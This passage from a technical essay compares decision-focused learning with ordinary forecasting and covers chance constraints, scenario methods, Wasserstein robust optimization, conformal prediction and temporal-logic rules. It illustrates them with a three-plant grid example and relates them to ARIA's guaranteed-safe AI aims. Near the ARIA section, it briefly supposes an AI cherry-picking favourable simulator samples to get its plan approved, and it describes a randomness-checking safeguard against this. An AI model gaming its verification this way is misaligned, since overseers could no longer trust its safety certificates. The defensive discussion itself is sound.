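The 19 per cent is the effect of the whole system, which replaced a spreadsheet, pooled data across facilities, used population estimates where records were poor, and allocated stock directly to facilities instead of through districts. The method did beat existing approaches on historical data, but the field trial did not include districts using the same system with ordinary training. The trial is therefore strong evidence for combining forecasting with optimization, but much weaker evidence for training on decisions.

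### When ordinary forecasting is better

Theory helps to explain these mixed results. A forecasting model is well specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true relationship, as when both are straight lines. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows that when the model is well specified, ordinary estimation can learn much faster than training on decisions.

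Their simplest example has one decision and one unknown parameter. With ordinary estimation, the average regret is σ²/(2n), where n is the number of data points and σ² is the variance of the noise. In simulations with up to 2,048 points, the regret from decision-focused training fell only roughly as n^(−2/3). Ten times as much data therefore cuts the regret by a factor of ten with ordinary estimation, but by a factor of less than five with decision-focused training.

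The reason is that regret discards information. If C's price was £30 on a windy day, forecasts of £25 and £45 would both have led to the right plan, so both have zero regret. Ordinary regression uses the actual price of £30 to learn how wind affects the price. Hu and colleagues' proof of faster rates also requires near-ties between plans to be fairly rare. Without that condition, they can guarantee only the same slower rate for both methods.

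Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, extend the comparison to nonlinear costs. They prove that with a well-specified model and enough data, ordinary estimation is no more likely than the alternatives to exceed any given level of regret. With a misspecified model, the ranking reverses.

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that decision-focused training has the advantage over ordinary estimation only when the model is wrong enough. When the model is nearly right, ordinary estimation can still make very large regrets less likely, so the slight error in every real model is not by itself a reason to choose decision-focused training.

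Ordinary training is probably the better choice for a planner with a good forecasting model and limited data. Mandi and colleagues mention a delivery-routing study with fewer than 200 examples in which decision-focused training brought no benefit. The case for decision-focused training is stronger when the model has to stay simple and there are many past decisions to learn from.

Ordinary forecasts are also easier to check. Hu and colleagues point out that a planner can judge whether a predicted price is plausible. A decision-focused forecast of £40 for a true price of £49 has no regret and no SPO+ loss, so training would not correct it. The solver would certify a cost of £5,300, and the bill would be £5,750. The plan is right, but anyone who budgeted the certified figure would be £450 short.

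### Better averages and single bad days

Suppose C's price is equally likely to be £40 or £58. Its average is £49, so A and C cost £5,750 on average, £50 less than A and B. Any method that minimizes average cost will correctly choose A and C. But when C's price is £58, that plan costs £6,200, £400 more than A and B. If the price jumped to £200, the difference would be £7,500. Better training cannot remove this risk, because the forecast of the average is already perfect.

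Average demand can be the wrong thing to forecast, even if the forecast is perfect. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, explains that average prices are enough to find the plan with the lowest expected cost when the objective is linear, but that averages are not enough when the constraints are uncertain. If demand is equally likely to be 135 MW or 165 MW, the average is 150 MW and the solver chooses A and C. Half the time, demand is 165 MW and the grid falls 5 MW short unless another plant can start.

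Mandi and colleagues note that almost all the methods they survey assume that the constraints are known. If they are not, the chosen plan may be infeasible, and regret is not clearly defined unless the model includes a way to repair the plan. If B can start late, the regret on a 165 MW day is the £300 that the late start adds to the bill. If B cannot start in time, some customers lose power, and the program assigns no cost to that. Chung and colleagues avoid this problem by forecasting a range of possible demands and minimizing the expected shortage, but a low average does not rule out a large shortage on a particular day.

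The theoretical results about large regrets do not fill this gap either. Elmachtoub and colleagues measure a plan's regret by its expected cost over all outcomes, and the randomness in their results comes from the training data. The results therefore describe the risk that the training data leads to a plan that is poor on average, not the risk that a plan does badly on a particular day.

Some researchers are adding protection against bad outcomes. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) combines the SPO loss with robust optimization, which plans for the worst case within stated limits. *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds constraints that must hold with a chosen probability. In both cases the protection comes from these additions, not from training on average regret. An operator who only switches to decision-focused training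 may save money over a year, but still has no figure for the chance that tomorrow's demand will exceed 160 MW.

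## Guarantees when the inputs are uncertain

To put a figure on the chance that demand exceeds 160 MW, the operator needs a probability distribution for demand, or at least some facts about one. Operations research has methods for both cases. The oldest is the chance constraint, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced in 1959. It is a constraint that must hold with at least a stated probability. Write x for the plan, ξ for the uncertain quantities and f(x, ξ) ≤ 0 for the condition the plan has to meet. Then:

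> P(f(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the highest acceptable probability of failure. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (2021) gives examples from several industries. Electricity companies limit the loss-of-load probability, the chance that the available plants cannot meet peak demand. Supply-chain planners limit the chance of running out of stock.

### What each assumption costs

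Suppose the operator of the three plants wants the probability of a shortage to be at most 1 per cent. A plant that is on can follow demand up to its maximum, so a shortage occurs only if demand exceeds the combined capacity of the plants that are on.

Suppose also that demand is normally distributed with a mean of 150 MW and a standard deviation of 8 MW. A normal quantity exceeds its mean by more than 2.326 standard deviations only 1 per cent of the time, so capacity must be at least 150 + 2.326 × 8 = 168.6 MW. Plants A and C, with 160 MW, would fall short in 10.6 per cent of hours, compared with about one hour in 11,000 for A and B, with 180 MW. The cheapest plan within the limit is therefore A and B.

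The normal distribution may be wrong, however. If the operator trusts only the mean and standard deviation, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality still applies. For any distribution, the probability of exceeding the mean by k standard deviations or more is at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this bound to 1 per cent gives k = √99, or about 9.95, and raises the capacity needed to 229.6 MW, which requires all three plants.

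| What the operator relies on | Capacity needed | Plants on | Cost if demand is 150 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is exactly 150 MW | 150 MW | A and C | £5,550 |
| Demand is normal, with a known mean and standard deviation | 168.6 MW | A and B | £5,800 |
| Only the mean and standard deviation are known | 229.6 MW | A, B and C | £6,100 |

The last £300 pays for protection against strange distributions. For example, demand could be about 148 MW in 93.4 per cent of hours and just over 180 MW in the other 6.6 per cent. That distribution has almost exactly the right mean and standard deviation, but A and B would fall short in one hour in 15. The mean and standard deviation alone do not rule it out, though an engineer might call it absurd.

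A better forecast reduces these costs, so AI can save money here without weakening the guarantee. If a learned forecast cut the standard deviation from 8 MW to 4.3 MW, A and C would meet the 1 per cent limit under the normal distribution and the operator would save £250. The guarantee would depend on the 4.3 MW figure being correct, but not on how the forecaster works. Without the normal assumption, the standard deviation would have to fall to about 1 MW to allow the same plan.

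The operator also has to decide what the 1 per cent applies to. If each hour has a 1 per cent chance of a shortage, the chance of at least one shortage in a day could be as high as 24 per cent. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of any shortage during the day, which is stricter and usually harder to compute.

### Using samples in place of a distribution

An operator with plenty of past data can use the scenario approach, which avoids choosing a probability distribution. The operator draws samples of the uncertain quantities and requires the plan to work for every sample.

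In the simplest case, the operator decides only how much capacity to have, and buys enough for the highest of N past demands. The risk that demand will exceed this capacity is above 1 per cent only if all N samples missed the top 1 per cent of the distribution. For independent samples, this has probability 0.99 to the power N, which falls below one in a million at N = 1,375. The operator can then be almost certain that the risk is at most 1 per cent, whatever the distribution.

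With more decisions, the plan can adapt itself to the samples, so it needs more of them. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) gives a standard formula for convex problems:

> N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

Here d is the number of decision variables and β is the acceptable chance that the samples are so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. With ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, the formula gives 4,764 samples. Raising confidence by making β a thousand times smaller adds only 1,382 samples, whereas tightening the limit by halving ε doubles the number of samples.

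*Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) uses the term "support scenarios" for the samples whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d of them, which is why the formula contains d. The other samples did not affect the solution, so they work like tests that it has passed.

Unit commitment isn't convex, so this formula does not cover its on/off decisions. *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (2024) includes sample bounds that do not require convexity. If the operator chooses from a finite list of K on/off patterns, ln(K/β)/ε samples are also enough to test them all. Testing the eight patterns for the three plants takes 1,590 samples. A hundred plants over 24 hours have 2^2400 patterns, which take about 168,000 samples to test, or 459 years of records if each sample is a full day.

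A simulator can produce that many samples in an afternoon, but the guarantee then applies only to the simulated demand. The same is true of a generative AI model that produces realistic demand patterns. It could help an operator explore unusual days, but even a million samples from it would not make its probabilities correct.

### Planning for every distribution nearby

Another way to handle an unknown distribution is distributionally robust optimization, which plans for a whole set of distributions, called an ambiguity set. In the Chebyshev calculation, for example, the ambiguity set contained every distribution with a mean of 150 MW and a standard deviation of 8 MW. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) traces the idea to a 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order.

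They instead build the set from past samples, giving each sample equal probability and including every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of this sample distribution. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Raising every demand by 2 MW gives a distance of 2 MW, while moving 1 per cent of the probability up by 9 MW gives a distance of 0.09 MW.

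That second case shows why rare events are hard to guard against. Suppose the ambiguity set is centred on the normal distribution above. With A and B on, a distribution only 0.087 MW away can put the highest 1 per cent of demands above 180 MW and break the 1 per cent limit. With all three plants on, breaking the limit takes a distance of 0.69 MW. A and B are therefore enough if the set has a radius of 0.05 MW. At 0.1 MW the operator needs all three plants, and at 0.7 MW no plan meets the limit.

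Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's main statistical result is a finite-sample guarantee. If the radius is large enough for the number of samples, the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. The worst-case average cost over the set is then an upper limit on the true average cost, with the same confidence. A chance constraint that holds for every distribution in the set also holds for the true one. The guarantee requires independent samples from a single distribution whose extreme values become rare quickly enough.

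The guarantee weakens as the number of uncertain quantities, m, grows. With one quantity, the required radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data. With more than two, it shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m), so halving it takes 1,024 times as much data for ten quantities and almost 17 million times as much for 24 separate hourly demands.

Even in low dimensions, the formula gives a larger radius than necessary. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation, in which the planner tries several radii and tests the resulting plans on data held back. This should give better plans, but the theorem does not cover a radius chosen this way.

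For many cost functions, the search over infinitely many distributions can be rewritten as an ordinary convex program, often a linear one, so a solver can still prove that its plan is optimal. The method can often also produce the distribution under which the plan performs worst, which gives an auditor a concrete case to examine.

### Margins around a learned forecast

Conformal prediction adds a margin to any forecast, including one from a neural network that nobody can interpret. In its simplest form, the operator trains the forecaster on one set of days and tests it on another. For an upper limit on demand:

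1. Record how far actual demand exceeded the forecast on each of, say, 999 test days, counting overestimates as negative.
2. Sort these errors and take the 990th smallest.
3. Add it to tomorrow's forecast.

If tomorrow is the same kind of day as the test days, there is then at least a 99 per cent chance that its demand will be at or below the result. This is because tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 99 per cent chance of being among the lowest 990.

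If the forecast is 150 MW and the 990th error is 17 MW, the operator needs 167 MW and runs A and B. If a better AI model reduces that error to 9 MW, the operator needs 159 MW and can run A and C. The guarantee is the same in both cases, so a poor forecasting model makes the plan more expensive but no less safe than promised.

But the 99 per cent is an average over all days. If one day in 100 falls in a heatwave and the margin is too small on all of those days, the average can still be 99 per cent. An operator who cares most about heatwaves needs a separate margin for them, and there may be few past heatwaves to calculate it from.

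Engineers also have to keep the test days separate from the choice of model. If they try 20 forecasters on the same 999 days and keep the one with the smallest margin, that margin is probably too small. Kim and colleagues deal with a related problem in their framework for adding chance constraints to any AI model. A second model predicts whether a proposed action is safe, and the framework measures its error rate on labelled examples. Because those examples also influence training, the framework uses a cautious estimate of that rate. In their experiments, unsafe outcomes were up to 28 times rarer than with earlier methods in production planning, 140 times in simulated robot control and 3 times in text generation, with similar performance.

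### What has to stay true tomorrow

Each of these methods relies on some link between past and future:

| Method | What has to be true of future data | What the operator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint with a normal distribution | It follows the fitted distribution | An exact limit on the risk |
| Chebyshev bound | It has the stated mean and standard deviation | A limit for any shape of distribution |
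| Scenario approach | It comes from the same distribution as the independent samples | A limit that holds with confidence 1 − β |
| Wasserstein ambiguity set | Its distribution lies within the chosen radius | A limit for every distribution in the set |
| Conformal prediction | The new error is as likely as any past one to take each place in the ranking | A limit on average over all days |

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that designers of AI systems should assume that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. Their example is an autonomous car that has driven a million miles safely. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only if other drivers do not become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

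Of the methods in the table, the Wasserstein set deals with change most directly, because the operator can widen it. But the wider set covers every change up to a given size, not just the likely ones. Suppose average demand has risen by 2 MW since the operator collected the data. A and B can handle that, since the capacity needed rises only from 168.6 to 170.6 MW. But a set with a radius of 2 MW also contains distributions with many more extreme hours, and even all three plants together can't meet the 1 per cent limit for all of those. An operator who knows what kind of change to expect can get a much cheaper guarantee by specifying that change instead of widening the set.

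### Wind power and overloaded lines

*Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett, 2012) applies chance constraints to wind power on full-sized grid models. Operators normally set each power station's output for the expected wind. When the wind differs from the forecast, the stations make up the difference in fixed shares. The resulting flows can overload a transmission line, which may heat up, sag and disconnect.

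In their version, the optimizer chooses both the outputs and the shares, and must keep the probability of an overload on each line below a set level. They treat wind errors at different farms as independent and normal, and use the linear DC model of power flow. Each line's flow is then also normal, so the constraint has the same form as the capacity calculation above. The expected flow plus a multiple of its standard deviation must not exceed the line's limit.

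The problem is convex, but commercial solvers failed on large grids. One ran for almost an hour on a Polish grid model with 2,746 buses without finding a feasible plan. Bienstock and colleagues instead added constraints a few at a time, as the solver's solutions violated them, and solved problems of this size in about half a minute or less.

In a test on a model of the Polish power grid, wind supplied 20 per cent of the power. Under the standard method, two lines were overloaded half the time and another a third of the time. With chance constraints, the highest probability of an overload was 200 times smaller, and the cost rose by less than 1 per cent.

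They also checked what happens when the wind does not follow a normal distribution. On a model of the Bonneville Power Administration's grid in the American Pacific Northwest, they planned for an overload probability of at most 2.27 per cent per line, then simulated other kinds of wind error:

| Actual distribution of wind errors | Highest probability of an overload |
|---|---|
| Normal, as planned | 2.27% |
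| Logistic | 1.32% |
| Student's t, with very heavy tails | 1.65% |
| Cauchy | 2.76% |
| Laplace | 2.97% |
| Weibull, strongly lopsided | 4.57% |

The worst case was about double the limit, which is fairly reassuring. Errors in the forecast's mean did more damage, raising the probability of an overload to as much as 15 per cent when the mean was off by 25 per cent. The same error in the standard deviation raised it to less than 6 per cent. The test is also less informative about much stricter limits, because distributions that look alike at 2 per cent can differ enormously at one in 10,000.

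These were simulations. Each limit applied to one line at a time, so the chance of an overload somewhere on the grid could be much higher. Vrakopoulou, Margellos and colleagues extended chance constraints to day-ahead planning in *A probabilistic framework for security constrained reserve scheduling* (2012). Their method also chooses how much reserve to buy and keeps the grid secure if any single component fails.

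### Probability limits in European markets

Grid operators now use limits of this kind, mostly to decide how much reserve to buy. According to N-SIDE's *How are reserves dimensioned in Europe?*, European rules require operators to cover at least 99 per cent of past imbalances between supply and demand, using at least a year of records. This is a 1 per cent chance constraint that assumes future imbalances will resemble past ones. A year has 8,760 hours, but imbalances in neighbouring hours tend to be similar, so a year of records provides far fewer independent samples.

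The same rules require enough reserve to replace the largest single source of supply. The three plants could not meet this requirement, because B and C cannot cover average demand without A. Some operators combine the two requirements by adding the probability of breakdowns to the record of imbalances. If A broke down in 2 per cent of hours, the chance of a shortage would be about 1.8 per cent even with all three plants on, so a solver could prove that no schedule meets the 1 per cent limit.

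Since September 2025, Switzerland's grid operator, Swissgrid, has calculated a separate reserve requirement for each four-hour block of the following week (*Balancing Roadmap Switzerland 2026–2030*). The inputs include past imbalances and the loss of the largest power station. The change has had a modest effect so far, as the requirements for different blocks have mostly differed by less than 50 MW. Europe has no standard method for sizing reserves. In a master's thesis, Colpani (2026) compares eight methods, some of them taken from operators' practice.

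Meeting a risk limit can also cost too much. For seasons when hydroelectric plants cannot offer enough reserve to meet the security criteria, *Scarcity Mitigation and Risk-Averse Clearing Model in the Swiss Reserve Market* proposes a way to weigh the cost of buying reserve against the risk of relaxing the criteria. A solver can then inform the choice of ε but cannot settle it, because the choice is partly a decision about how much money to spend.

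Denmark's market rules include a chance constraint. The grid operator, Energinet, lets owners of unpredictable resources sell reserve if the amount they offer has at least a 90 per cent chance of being available. *Aggregator of Electric Vehicles Bidding in Nordic FCR-D Markets* (2024) lists wind turbines, heat pumps, electric cars and supermarket freezers among the resources that can take part under this "P90 requirement".

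*Leveraging P90 Requirement* (Gade, Bindner and Kazempour, 2024) turns the rule into an optimization problem for a company that controls the charging of electric cars. The offer must be available in all 1,440 minutes of a day with a probability of at least 90 per cent, which is a joint chance constraint. Since past charging may not resemble future charging, the constraint must hold for every distribution in a Wasserstein set around the data. The resulting problem is a mixed-integer program with one 0/1 variable for each sampled day, which determines whether the offer may fail on that day. Increasing the radius of the Wasserstein set leads to smaller offers and less profit, but also to fewer failures.

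Under Energinet's definition, the 90 per cent applies "when the prognosis is assumed to be correct". This resembles the condition in guaranteed-safe AI that a guarantee holds only with respect to the world model. Energinet can also check afterwards how often a seller fell short, for example over three months, and can withdraw the seller's right to take part. But 90 days are too few for a precise check. A seller with a true failure rate of 10 per cent would fail on more than nine of the 90 days in about four of every ten such periods.

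### ARIA's target in the same notation

ARIA wants a guarantee with the same mathematical form. Dalrymple describes an infinite family of plausible starting conditions for the AI's environment. For every condition in the family, the share of trajectories that turn out to be unsafe should be at most p. A trajectory is everything that happens after the start, including the AI's actions. Compare this with a chance constraint over an ambiguity set:

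> ARIA: for every condition C in the family, P(the trajectory from C is unsafe) ≤ p
>
> Operations research: for every distribution P in the set, P(f(x, ξ) > 0) ≤ ε

In 2012, Bienstock and colleagues wrote a constraint of the second kind for overloaded lines, using a set of possible means and variances for the wind. Gade and colleagues use another for reserve offers. This type of guarantee therefore already existed, and the ambitious part of ARIA's plan is what it wants to put into the formula.

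An ambiguity set usually contains distributions of a few inputs, such as tomorrow's demand. ARIA's framework is meant to include whole dynamic models, which describe how one event leads to the next. Such a model gives a set of distributions at every step, as in the formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple suggests using convex sets, which are closely related to ambiguity sets.

Dynamic models matter because an AI system's actions can change the probabilities. Unlike the three-plant schedule, a controller that tells thousands of electric cars when to charge changes electricity demand, so records from before its introduction are not samples of later demand. In the forms above, the scenario approach and conformal prediction give no guarantee here without a model of how drivers and cars respond.

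Researchers have applied some of these methods to dynamic models. *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (2023) applies the sample formula to systems that move randomly between states, with transition probabilities that are uncertain. *Inner approximations of stochastic programs for data-driven stochastic barrier function design* (2023) uses the scenario approach to construct barrier functions, which can put an upper bound on the probability that a system enters an unsafe region. ARIA's list of acceptable proofs includes barrier certificates.

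Another difference is that the three-plant problem tests a fixed choice of plants, whereas ARIA wants to judge a policy, which may be a neural network. Operations research has simple policies, such as the shares in Bienstock and colleagues' method, which set how each power station responds to any change in the wind. But those responses are straight-line functions, which is why the line flows stay normally distributed and the problem stays convex. With a neural network, generally neither is true, so proving the same kind of limit takes other methods.

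A limit on whole trajectories is also much stricter than a limit on single hours. At 1 per cent per hour, the three-plant grid could be short of power for about 88 hours a year. To keep the chance of any shortage in a year below 1 per cent, a cautious operator would limit the chance of a shortage in each hour to about one in 876,000. Even with normal demand, meeting that limit takes about 188 MW of capacity, which requires all three plants.

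At such low probabilities, the choice of assumptions matters most. ARIA's sample specification has a limit of one in 10,000. If demand is normal, meeting that limit for a single hour requires 179.8 MW, which A and B can just supply. If only the mean and standard deviation are known, it requires about 950 MW, almost four times what the three plants can produce. The scenario formula with ten variables requires 476,311 samples, or about 1,300 years of daily records.

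No grid has such records, so most of the samples would have to come from a simulator, and an AI trying to get its plan approved could pick the favourable ones. ARIA's thesis includes a possible safeguard, in which the certificate would be the full record of a randomized calculation and the checker would confirm that its random numbers match a public source the AI does not control. That would show that the samples were drawn fairly from the simulator, but people would still have to audit the simulator.

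## Rules over time written as constraints

Grid and delivery companies have many rules about order and timing, such as how long a shortage may last and what has to follow it. A limit on the probability of a shortage does not cover these rules, but temporal logic, a family of formal languages, can express them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that safety specifications can use temporal logic, whereas the reward functions that train many AI systems typically cannot express the same properties. In power and logistics, however, temporal logic should be compared with the constraints already in use, which can express a lot about time.

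### Always, eventually and until

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, deals with quantities that change over time. Its basic statements compare a number with a limit, for example "reserve is at least 20 MW". Users combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and with three operators that carry time windows:

- always[a,b] P: P holds at every moment between a and b from now.
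- eventually[a,b] P: P holds at one or more moments in that window.
- P until[a,b] Q: Q becomes true at some moment in the window, and P holds up to then.

Delivery rules fit this language well. A slot between 9 and 11 uses "eventually", and a ban on delivering a parcel before collecting it uses "until". Operators can also be nested, so the rule that a refrigerated load may spend no more than 30 minutes at a time above 8°C becomes always (eventually[0,30] temperature ≤ 8).

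STL also has a robustness score, which is positive when a schedule meets a rule and negative when it breaks it. The size of the score measures by how much the schedule meets or breaks the rule.

| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| Reserve ≥ 20 | Reserve − 20 |
| Not P | Minus the score of P |
| P and Q | The lower of the two scores |
| P or Q | The higher of the two scores |
| Always P | The lowest score of P in the window |
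| Eventually P | The highest score of P in the window |

Suppose the operator of the three plants has this rule: whenever reserve falls below 20 MW, it must be back within two hours. Reserve here means the combined capacity of the plants that are on, minus demand. An hour with enough reserve satisfies the rule by itself, so the rule comes down to always (eventually[0,2] reserve ≥ 20). With A and B on for five hours, capacity is 180 MW:

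| Hour | Demand (MW) | Reserve (MW) | Highest reserve in this hour and the next two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 165 | 15 | 15 | −5 |
| 3 | 170 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 165 | 15 | | |
| 5 | 150 | 30 | | |

The schedule's score is the lowest value in the last column, −5, so the schedule falls 5 MW short of the rule. Starting plant C in hour 4 adds 60 MW of capacity and raises the score to 10. C can run at zero output, so following the rule costs the operator only the £300 to start C.

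The score is a margin in megawatts, not a probability. It needs care when a rule mixes units, because margins of 5 MW and 0.1 hertz combine to a score of 0.1.

### Timing rules that planners already use

Unit commitment models often include minimum running times. For plant A, "once started, run for three hours" becomes:

> u(t+1) − u(t) ≤ u(t+k) for k = 1, 2, 3

If A is off in hour t and on in hour t+1, the left side equals 1, so A has to be on in hours t+1, t+2 and t+3. In every other case the left side is 0 or −1 and the constraint has no effect. The line for k = 1 is always true, so only the other two restrict A. In STL this is an "always" rule with another "always" inside it. The rule adds no variables, because the model already has the switches.

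Plans for restoring power after a disaster contain similar rules. In *Distribution Grid Reconfiguration and Restoration via Linearizable Multi-phase Power Flow Modeling* (2026), repaired lines must stay in service, crews can restore only a limited number of lines per period, and all the lines must be restored by a deadline. *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026) also uses constraints to rule out invalid switching sequences. Both papers express their timing rules with ordinary 0/1 variables.

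The reserve rule takes a little more work. It needs a new 0/1 variable z(t) for each hour, which may equal 1 only if that hour has enough reserve:

> reserve(t) = 100u(t) + 80v(t) + 60w(t) − demand(t)
>
> reserve(t) ≥ 20 − M(1 − z(t))
>
> z(t) + z(t+1) + z(t+2) ≥ 1

When z(t) = 1, the second line requires at least 20 MW of reserve. When z(t) = 0, it requires only 20 − M, where M is large enough that the constraint has no effect. The third line requires z(t) = 1 in at least one hour of every three. Over 24 hours, the three plants have 72 binary (0/1) switches, and the rule adds 24 more binary variables, for a total of 96.

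Since the rule is part of a MIP, a solver can certify results about it. Suppose demand is 225 MW for three hours in a row. Even with all three plants on, reserve is only 15 MW, so with M = 20 the second line gives z(t) ≤ 0.75 for each hour. A 0/1 variable below 1 must be 0, so the three values add up to 0, which contradicts the third line. This proves that no schedule can follow the rule, and the proof uses only the combining and rounding steps of a VIPR certificate.

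Constraints can express some rules more easily than STL can. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) proposes an extension because STL cannot express rules about total time, and illustrates it with a standard for connecting small generators to the grid. The MIP can limit low reserve to a total of three hours a day with one added constraint, z(1) + … + z(24) ≥ 21.

### Why some rules take so long to solve

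The 24 new variables multiply the number of on/off patterns by almost 17 million. Solvers never check most of them, but the relaxation has to be tight enough to rule them out, and that depends partly on M. If the solver sets every z(t) to one-third, the third line holds. With M = 20, the second line still requires 6.7 MW of reserve in each hour. With M = 1,000, it requires −647 MW, so the rule has no effect in the relaxation and the solver has to branch.

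A very large M also magnifies rounding errors. If the solver accepts 0.999999 as 1 and M is a million, reserve can be 1 MW too low. Here M = 20 is large enough because the plants must always meet demand, so reserve cannot be negative. *Robustness-Based Synthesis for Time Window Temporal Logic Specifications via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) finds tight values for M by solving small linear programs once, before planning starts.

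Nesting one rule inside another also makes the model larger. Suppose reserve, once restored, must last at least two hours. The model then needs another variable y(t), with y(t) ≤ z(t) and y(t) ≤ z(t+1), and the requirement becomes y(t) + y(t+1) + y(t+2) ≥ 1. The solver can treat y(t) as continuous, so the rule adds no binaries, but each check now covers four hours instead of three. The windows of nested rules add up, and a longer horizon adds variables of every kind.

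Sertac Karaman and co-authors turned a simpler temporal logic into a mixed-integer program in 2008. In *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017), an extended version of a 2014 paper, Raman, Donzé and colleagues did this automatically for full STL, with two encodings. The first uses a binary variable, like z(t), for each basic statement at each time step, and determines only whether the rule holds. The second calculates the robustness score, so the solver can maximize the safety margin, but it needs a binary variable for every candidate in every minimum and maximum. For the reserve rule over 24 hours, the second encoding needs 88 binary variables, compared with 24 for the first.

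Their tests had 30 time steps and no physical system to slow the solver down. A rule with the same always-eventually form as the reserve rule took less than a hundredth of a second with the simpler encoding and 0.14 seconds with the score. A more deeply nested rule about three quantities took 0.22 seconds with the simpler encoding and 239 seconds with the score. With the score, the two rules produced programs with almost the same number of constraints, 1,282 and 1,330, so size alone does not explain why one took so much longer. Raman and colleagues could not pinpoint the cause. They also prove that rules built only from "and" and "always" need no binary variables, so a plain requirement for 20 MW of reserve in every hour adds almost no computation.

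Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, found a way to shrink the remaining choices. To satisfy an "eventually", the solver only has to pick one moment from a list. Kurtz and Lin number the moments in binary and give the solver one 0/1 variable per digit. Each digit rules out about half the list, so a single "eventually" over 24 hours takes five binaries instead of 24. They tested this on a simulated robot with Gurobi:

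| Task | Time steps | Binaries, standard | Binaries, new | Seconds, standard | Seconds, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit one of two targets, then a goal | 25 | 1,216 | 89 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Same | 50 | 2,616 | 166 | 749 | 13.3 |
| Reach a goal through narrow passages | 25 | 624 | 318 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| Same | 50 | 1,124 | 619 | 169 | 158 |
| Collect keys before passing doors | 25 | 3,432 | 2,355 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
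| Same | 50 | 11,832 | 8,433 | Over 7,500 | 1,392 |

Doubling the horizon of the first task made the standard encoding more than 1,100 times slower. The new encoding has fewer binaries, but it was slower than the standard one on the short narrow-passages task, apparently because Gurobi's presolving could exploit the standard encoding's extra variables. With presolving switched off, the standard encoding took over an hour and the new one about a minute.

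The new encoding would not help with the reserve rule either. The day contains 22 overlapping three-hour windows, and each would need two binaries, or 44 in total. The standard encoding needs only 24 because neighbouring windows share the same z(t). Kurtz and Lin warn that rules with few basic statements and many nested choices can need more binaries under the new encoding than under the standard one.

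### Other solvers, and rules for data centres

Some newer methods do not use MIP solvers. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use Z3, a solver that combines logic with arithmetic, to plan for teams of robots. Out of 720 random problems, Z3 solved 679, while the MIP solvers Gurobi and SCIP solved 695 and 471. Z3 did relatively better as horizons grew and worse as teams grew, because their MIP encoding counts interchangeable robots together while their Z3 encoding tracks each one. When they blocked part of a planned route, Z3 usually found a new plan in less than half the original solving time. Fast replanning could help a grid operator who has just lost a power line, though the comparison did not include grid planning.

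The method in *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani, 2026) lists the ways to satisfy a rule and tries the most promising first. Over five hours, for example, there are four minimal ways to satisfy the reserve rule: enough reserve in hour 3, in hours 1 and 4, in hours 2 and 4, or in hours 2 and 5. Once the method picks one, no yes-or-no choices about the rule remain.

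Their test used three to eight simulated vehicles with nonlinear motion. The method found a plan every time, in 13 to 135 seconds. SCIP found plans in all ten runs with three or four vehicles but in only one of ten with eight, despite a limit of nearly three hours per run. However, the method relies on a local solver, so its failure to find a plan would not prove that none exists, and the plans it finds come without a dual bound. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues list certifying the best solution as possible future work.

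Data centres now face timing rules of this kind. When the grid voltage dips, a data centre may switch to its own power supply to protect its equipment. In Virginia in 2024, a transmission line fault caused about 1,500 MW of data centres to disconnect at once. *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) expresses rules from Energinet and from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, in STL. ERCOT's draft requires a data centre to return to 90 per cent of its earlier power use within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Energinet's rule sets three targets over 30 seconds.

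The system turns the rules into a mixed-integer program and returns either a controller that follows them or a proof that none exists. If none exists, it identifies the conflicting clauses and calculates the smallest change in equipment or workload that would remove the conflict. This improves on controllers tuned by hand, and the improvement comes from certified optimization. The proof covers the voltage dips in the model and uses a linear approximation of the data centre's internal network.

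Monir, Sadabadi and Soudjani (2025), in *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements*, did something similar for British rules on how quickly the grid's frequency must recover after a large loss of generation. They looked for the largest disturbance a grid can withstand without breaking the rules. Their equations are nonlinear, so they used the scenario approach instead of a MIP. They tested it on a nine-bus network.

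### Rules that go beyond one schedule

Everything so far concerns a single schedule with a deadline, but Dalrymple and colleagues have broader specifications in mind. For these, the alternative to a MIP is often a model checker, a program that examines every state a finite model can reach.

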